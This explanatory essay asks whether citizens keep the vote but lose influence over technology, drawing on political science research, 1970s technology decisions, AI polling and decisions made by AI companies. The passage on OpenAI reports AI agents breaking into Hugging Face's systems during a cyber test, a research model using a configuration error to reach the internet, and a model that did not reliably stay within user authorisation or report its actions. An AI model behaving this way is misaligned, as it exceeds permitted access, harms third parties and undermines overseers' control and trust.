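# Keeping the vote while losing influence over technology

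## What it means to keep the vote and lose influence

In a democracy, most citizens influence technology indirectly. They elect representatives, who pass laws and budgets that change what companies and public agencies build, buy and use. Political disempowerment means that this process stops working even though citizens keep the same right to vote. Elections take place on schedule, every adult can vote, and newspapers criticise the government freely, but the public no longer has much influence over who owns the technologies its economy and politics depend on, who makes the rules for them, or where organisations use them.

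The worry that citizens could keep the vote but lose influence over technology is older than artificial intelligence, and most of the theory behind it comes from political science, economics and philosophy. AI is the main current example because a small number of companies own the most capable systems, and those systems will affect people who have no stake in the companies. Whether citizens are losing influence is an empirical question, so the definitions must not assume the answer. Citizens may not be losing influence, or they may never have had much influence over technology to lose.

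### Formal and effective power

Formal political power is influence that the law gives people, such as the right to vote, stand for office and petition the government. Effective political power is the ability to change what governments and companies decide and do, whatever its source. A union that can stop the trains has effective power, and so does a bank too important for a government to let fail, although no constitution gave them that power.

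The history of the American ballot shows how people can keep the vote while losing influence. For much of the nineteenth century, parties printed their own ballots, and a politician who paid for a vote could often check that he had received it. A man who sold his vote under pressure had the same formal power as his neighbour but much less effective power. Massachusetts passed the first statewide law for secret, government-printed ballots in 1888, and by 1896 most Americans voted that way, as the philosopher Mathias Risse recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*. The reform made votes hard to buy, but it also made voting harder for people who could not read the new ballots, many of them immigrants or formerly enslaved, although it took away nobody's right to vote.

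Economists draw a similar line between *de jure* and *de facto* power, but not in quite the same place. In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson define de jure power as the power allocated by political institutions, such as constitutions and electoral systems. De facto power comes from collective action, brute force, lobbying or bribery. Outcomes depend on a group's effective political power, which is the sum of the two, because a working vote also changes what happens. In this framework, a right can lose value while its holder keeps it if an opponent gains de facto power. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for a democracy that survives while its economic institutions favour an elite.

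Political disempowerment is a lasting fall in citizens' effective political power while their formal political power stays the same. A single lost vote in parliament or one term of an unhelpful government does not count. Power here means the ability to change outcomes, whether or not citizens use it. A public that does not mind hospitals using AI to read X-rays, and leaves the matter to the hospitals, keeps its power as long as the practice would change if the public came to want something else and kept wanting it. Political scientists estimate this ability by measuring responsiveness, which is how much a government's likelihood of adopting a policy changes when public support for it changes.

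Saying that citizens' influence has fallen requires a comparison with some earlier time. That comparison can easily miss a loss, because citizens may keep the same influence over the decisions they have always influenced while the decisions that matter most move elsewhere. A parliament that controls farm subsidies as firmly as it did fifty years ago has still lost influence if farming now matters less and software matters more.

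### Ownership, governance and deployment

"Influence over technology" covers several different things, and a public can have one of them without the others.

Ownership concerns who holds the models, chips and data centres. A typical decision is whether a government builds a public data centre for its universities or rents computing time from a private company. Governance concerns who sets the rules. For example, a legislature might require outside testing before a developer releases a new model, or leave the testing to the developer. Deployment concerns where organisations use a system and on whom. For example, a city welfare office might have to decide whether a model should pick out benefit claimants for investigation.

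Voters who dislike their city's welfare software can vote out the mayor and may well get the software switched off, but they gain no influence over the company that trained the model. A national parliament can write strict rules for AI while foreign firms own every large data centre in the country. Public ownership does not guarantee public influence either, because officials can run a state data centre with as little regard for voters as any private board.

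The public influences ownership, governance and deployment in different ways. Investors and company boards make most ownership decisions, and a government affects these indirectly, through competition law, public spending and controls on foreign purchases. Legislatures deal with governance directly. Thousands of employers, schools, hospitals and agencies make deployment decisions, so a single national vote rarely affects more than a few of them. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in another. For example, a government that runs its tax office on one company's models will hesitate to pass a rule that might lead the company to withdraw them.

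### Coups, restricted suffrage and backsliding

In a coup, soldiers or officials take over the government by force or threat, and voters lose the power to choose who governs. Under restricted suffrage, some people cannot vote, or can vote only after passing tests designed to stop them. Both damage formal power, so neither is political disempowerment in the sense defined above.

A gap between formal and effective power can lead to the loss of formal power too. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of persistent elite power is the southern United States after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, but the old elites still controlled economic resources, had more education and were better able to act together. They blocked land reform and kept a low-wage, repressive economy in place. They also used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away again. This is a reason not to treat the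 vote as secure merely because it has survived so far, since people with little effective power are badly placed to defend their formal power.

Democratic backsliding is harder to tell apart from disempowerment. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines it as "state-led debilitation or elimination of the political institutions sustaining an existing democracy". She finds that open-ended coups and blatant fraud on election day have declined since the Cold War. Executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power, has become more common, and so has the strategic manipulation of elections. These methods work through elected and legal institutions, so a backsliding country can look from a distance as if nothing formal has changed. But in backsliding, someone in government is weakening a court, a legislature, a free press or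 an electoral authority. Citizens can lose influence over technology while all of these work as well as they ever did, and without anyone intending it.

In the United States both may be happening at once. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, explains that in V-Dem's rating the country has lost the liberal part, which means strong checks and balances, protection of individuals against the majority, and limits on government overreach.

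American evidence is hard to interpret because the public can lose influence over AI for different reasons. Suppose Congress passes an AI law and the president declines to enforce it. The public has lost influence, but the cause is a damaged check on the executive. Now suppose Congress never passes the law because its members do not understand the subject or fear that investment will go elsewhere. The institutions are intact, but the public still does not get the law it wants. Only the second case supports a claim about political disempowerment, though the two would look much the same in a count of enforced AI laws.

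### Post-democracy and inverted totalitarianism

The closest forerunner of the idea is post-democracy, a term the British sociologist Colin Crouch developed in a pamphlet and then in a 2003 book. He modelled it on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but its energy has gone elsewhere. Similarly, Crouch told Mark Carrigan in *Five minutes with Colin Crouch* (2013), a post-democratic society keeps and uses all the institutions of democracy, but they increasingly become "a formal shell", and the energy passes to small circles of politicians and business leaders.

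In the preface to *Post-democracy after the crises* (2020), Crouch attributes this to two main causes rather than to anyone in particular. Globalisation moved major economic decisions above the nation-state, the level at which democracy is concentrated. Meanwhile, the divisions of class and religion through which ordinary people had understood their political identity lost their meaning. His sharpest example comes from the European debt crisis, when the Greek and Italian parliaments voted, but only after international lenders had told them to back particular prime ministers or receive no help. Crouch adds that the example is too simple, because there were serious doubts about the democratic credentials of the outgoing governments.

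He has also never claimed that most western countries had arrived at post-democracy. He told Carrigan (2016), in *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, that there was "far too much lively politics for that". He uses the term for a direction in which countries are moving, which makes his claim hard to refute, since a country can have almost any amount of lively politics and still be moving that way. In 2003 he welcomed the internet as a counterweight to large corporations, but by 2020 he called that view naive, because the internet economy had produced colossal enterprises and given the very rich new ways to target voters. He describes voters as puppets of those who manipulate opinion, which would make public influence hard to measure. If an elite shapes what people want, getting it from their government doesn't prove that they have power.

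In *Inverted Totalitarianism* (2003), an article for the American magazine The Nation, the political theorist Sheldon Wolin made the harsher claim that the United States under George W. Bush shared Nazism's drive towards unlimited power but reversed its methods. The Nazis subordinated big business to the state, whereas in the United States, he argued, corporate power had come to dominate the political establishment. Inverted totalitarianism also depends on a population that feels powerless and "hardly votes at all", rather than the permanently mobilised one the Nazis wanted. Wolin traced the drive for total power to corporations and the capacities they gain when science and technology become part of capitalism.

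Wolin's concept is wider than political disempowerment. He also accused the government of discrediting constitutional limits, the courts of deferring to claims of national security, and the criminal justice system of bias against the powerless. These harm liberties and belong under backsliding. His article is a polemic from the months of the Iraq invasion and offers no measurements. People may also lose influence over technology while voting in large numbers and caring a great deal who wins, if the election does not change who controls it.

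Both men describe whole political systems, but political disempowerment can be narrower. A government might respond to voters on schools and pensions but hardly at all on AI.

### Whether a technology can itself be political

Crouch and Wolin look for the causes in society, but Langdon Winner's essay *Do artifacts have politics* (1980) raised the possibility that some lie in the technology. Winner distinguished two ways in which an artefact can be political. In the first, a design helps to establish a pattern of power, but a different design would have produced a different pattern. Roads and buses, for example, can serve everyone, or they can keep some people down by leaving them unable to reach suitable jobs. In the second, the technology is strongly tied to one pattern of power. Winner's example was atomic energy, which needs industrial, scientific and military elites to provide and protect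 it.

Risse argues that AI is political in the way roads are, and that it could greatly strengthen democracy, "but only with the right efforts". If he is right, the public loses influence over AI through choices about design, ownership and law, and later choices can restore it. If AI is more like atomic energy, the important decision is whether to build it at all, and rules made afterwards will mostly adjust the details of elite control.

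The atomic comparison has some merit. Training the most capable models takes more compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) than most organisations can afford, and the danger of misuse is a reason to guard the best models. But high costs don't determine who controls a technology. Railways and power grids are also expensive, and some countries have run them publicly and others privately. A trained model is also cheap to copy, unlike a reactor. On balance, Risse's view looks the more plausible of the two, with one reservation from Winner's essay. Large technical systems gather momentum, and people adapt their goals to them. A technology that was flexible at the start may become much less so once hospitals, banks and ministries have arranged their work around it.

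### The steps from a vote to a change in technology

Suppose most voters in a country want outside experts to test every powerful new AI model before its release. Five things have to go right for their votes to bring this about.

1. **Voters choose representatives.** The wish for testing has to affect who wins. It will not if all the candidates take the same position, if campaign money keeps the subject out of the race, or if voters care more about rents and hospital waiting lists.
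2. **The representatives have authority.** The body they sit in must have the legal power to make the rule. A city council or state legislature may lack it because a higher level of government has claimed the subject, and a national parliament has little hold over a developer that operates abroad.
3. **They are willing to use it.** In modern democracies the voters' wishes do not legally bind the people they elect. A representative may prefer to keep a donor, or may worry that a data centre will go to the next country.
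4. **They understand enough to use it.** A law that prescribes the wrong tests, or tests that a company can pass with paperwork, changes very little.
5. **The owners change what they do.** A developer can comply. It can also move, pay the fines, or redesign its product so that the law's definition no longer covers it.

Each of these steps can weaken without any change to the law on voting. Small losses compound, so voters can often fail to get their testing rule even when no single step looks broken. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the rest, they would get the rule about 59% of the time. If each worked eight times in ten, they would get it about 33% of the time.

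The steps affect one another. A representative who fears losing her seat has a reason to learn the subject, so strong pressure at the first step can repair failures at the third and fourth. Citizens also have other routes, including strikes, lawsuits and boycotts, although large groups find it hard to stay organised for long. Public influence can also take effect before any legislature votes, in which case a count of statutes would miss it. For example, a developer may accept outside testing because it expects a vote and wants to shape the terms.

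## How public influence is measured, and how much voters had over earlier technologies

Suppose 80% of a country's voters want to pay for things with their phones, and the banks make this possible because it lets them close branches. The voters get what they want, but they have no influence over the outcome, because the banks would have done the same if 80% had preferred cash.

The test of public influence is whether the outcome would have been different if the public had wanted something else. Because political outcomes are uncertain, the test is easiest to state in probabilities. If a government adopts 45% of the proposals most people favour and 15% of the proposals most people oppose, majority support raises the chance of adoption by 30 percentage points. The public therefore has influence, even though more than half of the proposals it favours fail. If another government adopts 60% of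 both kinds, its citizens get most of what they ask for, but their opinions make no difference.

Researchers measure public influence by comparing many decisions and checking whether popular proposals pass more often than unpopular ones, since nobody can rerun a decision with a different public. This comparison is misleading when something else varies along with public opinion. For example, if rich and ordinary voters usually want the same things, a government that listens only to the rich will appear to listen to everyone.

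### How a loss of influence can escape measurement

Even a perfect estimate of responsiveness would cover only part of the way from a vote to a change in technology. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that elected bodies can decide 60% of the important questions about a technology. On those questions, majority support raises the chance that a rule passes by 30 percentage points, and half of the rules that pass change what firms do. The public's overall influence is then:

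0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.09

In other words, on an average important question, majority support raises the chance of a change in firms' conduct by 9 percentage points.

Now suppose that elected bodies lose control of half the questions they used to decide, perhaps because companies settle them privately before any legislature has heard of them. The first number falls to 0.30 and the product to 0.045. The public has lost half its influence, although everyone has the same voting rights and legislators pay voters as much attention as before. A political scientist who studied only the decisions legislatures still make would find the same 30 points and report no change.

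Influence can also recover. If legislatures became twice as responsive on the questions they still decided, the product would return to 0.09. Anyone who claims that the public's influence has declined therefore has to check whether gains in one place have offset losses in another. The calculation is also crude, because it treats all questions as equally important and counts only influence through legislation.

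The best-known research concerns the middle number, the responsiveness of governments on the questions they do decide.

### Gilens and Page on who influences American policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure how much ordinary Americans influence federal policy when richer people and organised interests want something too. They used 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked people to support or oppose between 1981 and 2002. Gilens used the answers to estimate support at different income levels, including the 50th percentile (the middle) and the 90th. He and his assistants searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change happened within four years of the survey. They also recorded how many powerful interest groups were on each side.

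Gilens and Page first tested the opinions of average citizens, the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups separately, and each predicted what the government did. They then put all three into one regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so their estimated influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups.

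These coefficients are hard to interpret directly because of how the model transforms the opinion data. It is easier to look at how the predicted chance of a policy change moves when one group's support goes from low to high and the other two groups stay neutral.

| Whose support changes | Chance of change when support is low | Chance of change when support is high |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
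| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Low support among affluent citizens means that one in five favour the change, and high support means that four in five do. Low support among interest groups means that five groups strongly oppose the change and none favour it.

According to Gilens and Page, average citizens frequently get the policies they favour because they quite often want the same things as affluent Americans. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". On their account, the average citizen is in the same position as the bank customer who wanted to pay by phone.

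The findings have important limits. The three factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what determines policy lies outside the model. The affluent group is not very rich, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The data cover only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, which leaves out most narrow issues, such as a tax break for one or two firms, and probably many technical rules for an industry.

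### The dispute over these results

The opinions of average and affluent Americans are highly correlated across the proposals, at 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, doubted that a regression could separate the influence of two groups with such similar views. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, and ran a similar regression on it. In more than 20% of the trials, the regression estimated their influence as essentially zero.

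Two steps in this simulation made the false zero appear more often. Bashir kept only about 5% of his artificial datasets, those whose simpler statistics resembled the real ones, and this selection favoured datasets in which average citizens seemed to have little influence. He also converted a continuous outcome into a yes or no, which shrank the coefficients he meant to test. Without these two steps, the false zero appears in fewer than 1% of trials. Similar opinions make an estimate less precise, but they do not by themselves push it towards zero.

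Bashir's other main criticism is stronger. Gilens and Page wrote that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, "they generally lose". Average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides on 185 of the proposals, and Bashir found that average citizens got the outcome they preferred on 47% of those.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked more closely at the same 185 proposals. The rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But many of these wins came from blocking a change, which is easier than passing one in the American system. Changes that a majority of the rich favoured and a majority of the middle opposed went through 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that the middle favoured and the rich opposed.

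The 47% figure does not show that average citizens have influence, because a public with no influence would still win about half of its disagreements if officials decided them by tossing a coin. The gap between 37% and 26% is closer to a counterfactual test, because it compares what happens when the two groups swap sides. It suggests that the rich have an advantage of about 11 percentage points, which is much smaller than the regression implies.

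Researchers also dispute how much such an advantage matters. The political scientist Peter Enns had argued that middle-income Americans do not revolt because policy usually ends up about where they want it. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, countered that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison rested on 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policy outcomes would have differed between 1981 and 2004.

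Twenty outcomes could still matter a great deal. According to Gilens and Page, the two groups disagree on issues including trade restrictions, taxes and corporate regulation. A single trade agreement can affect more people than dozens of minor laws, so a count of wins does not measure how much each side gained.

### Why the data may not settle the question

Enns has since made a more fundamental criticism. In earlier work, Gilens tried to find out whose opinions count by keeping only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points, and many other researchers copied this method. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

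Proposals can be divided into those that the poor (people at the 10th income percentile) liked more than the affluent did and those they liked less. Within each group, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. But the proposals that the poor liked more than the affluent did passed less often on average, and they also tended to have the most support from the poor. When Gilens combined all the proposals, this lower success rate cancelled out the positive relationship between support and passage, so the poor appeared to have no influence.

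Enns added a variable to the model to record which group liked each proposal more. The coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He does not conclude from this that the poor have influence. When he simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the poor still seemed to matter, even after he removed Simpson's paradox from the analysis. The two groups' opinions are too similar for the data to show which group the government follows.

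The 2014 article used a different method, analyzing all the proposals in one model. Enns argues that its result is unreliable too, because it depends on how much of the similarity between the groups' opinions comes from survey error, which nobody knows. It is also unclear why proposals that the affluent like more pass more often. The affluent might have an advantage, or more powerful people might happen to share their views.

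Enns then treated the public as a single group and compared it with interest groups. Policy responded to both to a similar extent, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups. These can't be compared with the 2014 coefficients because they come from a different kind of model. This comparison is more useful for questions about technology, where the usual conflict is between the public and companies, but it does not show which members of the public the government listens to.

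None of this research measures the influence of the very rich. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of income. Their opinions reveal little about the power of someone who owns a large share of an AI company. The research also takes people's opinions as given, so it doesn't address Crouch's worry about who shapes them.

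### Evidence from other countries

Comparative research also suggests that the rich have a modest advantage. *Rich Have a Slight Edge* found one across about 3,000 policy proposals from thirty countries over almost forty years. Käppner, Joosten and colleagues studied welfare and redistribution in OECD countries and found some evidence that policy responds less to the poor than to other people, but no systematic bias towards the affluent over people on middle incomes.

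Party politics seems to explain some of the differences between income groups. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, used 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 to compare the influence of affluent people with that of partisanship, and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. López-Yagüe, in *The Median, the Partisan, and the Rich*, compared social spending in 20 European countries from 1985 to 2018 and found that left-wing governments responded to people with lower incomes and right-wing governments to people with higher incomes. If that is right, elections still affect economic policy, because the result determines whose preferences the government responds to.

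This research gives reasons to doubt that average voters have no influence at all, but it provides much less evidence about whether their influence has fallen. Gilens and Page give one estimate for the whole period from 1981 to 2002, before smartphones and social media became common. Their estimate also covers federal policy in general rather than technology.

### Three public decisions about technology in the 1970s

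Voters can only have lost influence over technology if they once had some. Three decisions from the 1970s suggest they did, at least in some cases.

By 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to open it but put the question to a referendum that November. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then passed a law against nuclear power, and the reactor never started.

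Few political decisions pass the counterfactual test so clearly. If about 15,000 people had switched sides, the plant would almost certainly have opened. The vote had this effect whatever the voters' motives, but it is less certain that the result reflected their views on nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, and his party won an absolute majority the following year.

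The American decision about supersonic airliners was less direct. In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing one, and Boeing won the contract to build it. Critics objected to the expense, sonic booms over people's homes and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. President Nixon supported the project, as did the unions whose members would build the plane. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding, the Senate agreed 51 to 46, and Boeing gave up the project.

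Citizens' groups had campaigned hard against the airliner and probably influenced Congress's decision, but it is difficult to say how many votes they changed. Some members opposed it simply because they thought it was a poor use of money. The decision made a difference, though the project might have failed later for commercial reasons. Britain and France kept paying for their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, and only 14 ever entered airline service. But Concorde flew for 27 years, which suggests that continued public funding could have got the American airliner flying too.

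In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the dispute was about recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings where scientists disagreed about the dangers. The city council called for a temporary halt to the riskier work and asked a board of local residents, most without scientific training, to study the matter. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council then made these conditions city law.

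The scientists in Cambridge eventually did most of what they had planned, but later and under rules the city had chosen. Counting only bans would miss this influence. The residents on the board had heard the arguments and could have recommended something stricter.

In all three cases, the public had leverage over the technology before it spread. The Austrian plant belonged to publicly owned utilities, the American government was paying for the airliner, and Harvard could not easily move its laboratories out of Cambridge. Each decision also came at a definite moment, when opponents could see what was at stake and knew which officials to pressure.

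### Technologies that spread without a vote

Many other important technologies, including personal computers, search engines, smartphones and social media, spread without any electorate or legislature deciding whether people should have them. In 2006, Facebook introduced its News Feed, which collected friends' activity on a single page. Hundreds of thousands of users protested, and the company added some privacy controls but kept the feed.

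Governments still helped these technologies grow. Public money paid for the early development of the internet, and a 1996 American law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. But in making these decisions, governments did not ask voters whether they wanted the technologies or on what terms.

A technology can spread without a vote and still be popular. Most people who bought a smartphone wanted one, and customers have some influence because they can refuse to buy. But a mother who refuses to give her son a phone cannot change a school in which all the other children have one. That would take a rule from someone with the authority to make it.

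Even in the 1970s, voters had only partial control over technology, and many technologies spread without a vote. In 1974 the French government adopted a huge nuclear power programme without a vote in parliament, and France went on to build more than 50 reactors. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, the year of the Zwentendorf referendum, but the British Parliament did not pass a law to regulate the technique until 1990.

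People remember Zwentendorf because the public won, so it is a poor guide to how often the public won in that period. A fair comparison would list the important technologies of the 1970s and of today, including the ones nobody argued about, and estimate how far public opposition could have changed the result for each. Without such a list, the historical cases show only that voters have sometimes had decisive influence over a technology, mostly when a public body owned it, paid for it or controlled the place where it was used. It is still unclear whether voters have such influence less often now.

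### What Americans want from AI policy

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted the government to do more about AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could come first. The article also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

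*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said that AI is moving too fast. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. But voters cared less about AI than about any of the other 12 issues in the poll. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so the organisation had an interest in showing that voters want more control.

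The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. If the September poll asked people to choose between the public and Silicon Valley billionaires, few would have chosen the billionaires, whatever they thought about AI policy. The pause Austin describes covers both AI development and data-centre construction, so someone might support it mainly because they do not want a data centre near their home. Its purpose, introducing safeguards, also gives people a reason to agree. The Quinnipiac question is a stricter test of support because it mentions a drawback. Even so, "independent safety standards" could mean anything from a voluntary checklist to a law that stops a company from releasing a model, and people who support such standards may disagree about which they want.

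Federal policy does not match these opinions. In late September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House under which they will regulate themselves. Austin argues that a few executives and officials have replaced the will of the people with their own preferences. That may be true, but the gap between opinion and policy is not enough to show it.

Popular proposals often fail in the United States, and did so long before the current argument about AI. In the data Gilens and Page used, changes supported by 80% of the public happened within four years only about 43% of the time. Changes supported by narrow majorities happened about 30% of the time. A safety law with 86% support could therefore easily fail without any fall in the public's influence. It is also too early to judge, since the same four-year test would give Congress until 2030 to act on a poll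 from autumn 2026.

Another reason is that voters may not be using the influence they have. A member of Congress who sees AI at the bottom of a list of 13 issues has little reason to expect to lose the next election for voting against regulation. If voters began to treat AI as they treat prices or health care, she might change her position quickly. But if AI became a major issue for voters, stayed one for several years and still had no effect on what Congress did, the case that voters have been disempowered would be much stronger.

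The most useful evidence would come from changes in opinion. Pollsters could ask the same question, with the costs stated, every year and in many places. Researchers could then check whether governments acted more often where support had grown, and whether companies changed their conduct as a result. They would also have to account for what the companies wanted. If Congress passed a testing law because the largest developers had asked for one to keep out smaller competitors, the gap between opinion and policy would close without any increase in the public's influence.

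## Decisions that the owners of AI systems make without a vote

Research on responsiveness covers questions that governments decide, but many important questions about AI never reach a government because the companies that own the systems decide them first. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, decide what to train, whether and when to release a model, which safety rules to follow, who may use a model and what to charge for it. US federal law does not require anyone's approval for these choices, although some states and the European Union now attach conditions to a few.

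### Training, release and safety rules

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how much a company can decide on its own. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. On OpenAI's scale, a critical model can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had written the scale, run the tests and judged the results, and it then delayed the release. A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its own safeguards were good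 enough for release, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused training twice. In July, AI agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when it had put new security requirements in place. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

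At the end of September OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The technology site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that it was the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" risk level for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI did not need any outside body's agreement to scrap the first model or release the second.

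A company can also change its rules for making such decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections.

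Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a company that pauses alone cannot stop its rivals. But it also supports legislation, because a law could hold every developer in a country to the same pause.

Apart from Anthropic's, most of these decisions were cautious, and voters might well have approved of them. Approval alone does not pass the counterfactual test, but the public may still have had some influence. OpenAI made its autumn decisions while politicians were investigating it and the press was reporting on its agents' break-ins, which gave it reasons to be careful beyond its own safety policy. Nobody outside the company can tell how much those reasons affected its decisions.

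### Access and prices

Developers also decide who can use their models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. There is a good argument for restricting a model that could help people attack computer systems. But by choosing partners, Anthropic also decides which banks and software companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses first, and a hospital it leaves out cannot appeal to any authority.

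Access to AI models can depend on relations between the companies that own them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, was buying Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the date, and said Cursor would get none of its future models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also acknowledged that the developers who used its models in Cursor would be most affected.

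OpenAI had a commercial interest too, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. The consultancy IDC, in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), argues that the withdrawal turns access to models into a way of competing. The practical harm was limited because developers could still connect Cursor to supported OpenAI models through their own accounts, and other companies sell coding models. OpenAI used a contractual right to leave after a change of ownership. That right would matter much more if the customer were a tax office or a hospital system with no other supplier.

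Companies also set prices. InfoCity lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to the model and $40 for each million it produces. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, costs a quarter as much. Competition limits what OpenAI can charge, so customers have some influence, but only in proportion to what they spend.

### Who controls the companies

At some of these companies, the other shareholders cannot outvote one or two people. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have a class of shares that carry ten votes each, and the founders hold most of them. In 2025, these shares gave Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together just over half at Alphabet, although they owned much smaller fractions of the companies.

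OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements. OpenAI is controlled by a non-profit foundation, which received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The same people filled most of the seats on the foundation's board and the company's. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

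Both companies present these arrangements as a way to make directors consider humanity's interests as well as profit. Neither arrangement lets the public choose or remove those directors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no one elected him.

Formal and effective power can differ inside companies too. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, although their legal authority to dismiss him had not changed. A foundation or trust that has never overruled a company's managers on something important may therefore have less control than its founding documents suggest.

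### Who owns the compute

Few other organisations could make different choices about frontier AI, because few can afford the compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 large computer clusters used for AI. Companies' share of the clusters' total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the computing power in 2025 was in the United States and 15% in China. These figures are more than a year old, and the researchers estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The figures also measure the share held by all companies together, not how many companies hold it.

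Nvidia designs most of the chips for training AI, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Karen Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy should have the keys* that a handful of companies now control the chips, cloud services, models and apps, which is more of the supply chain than any earlier technology companies controlled. Kornbluh, a former White House technology official who campaigns for stronger rules, gives no figures for this comparison.

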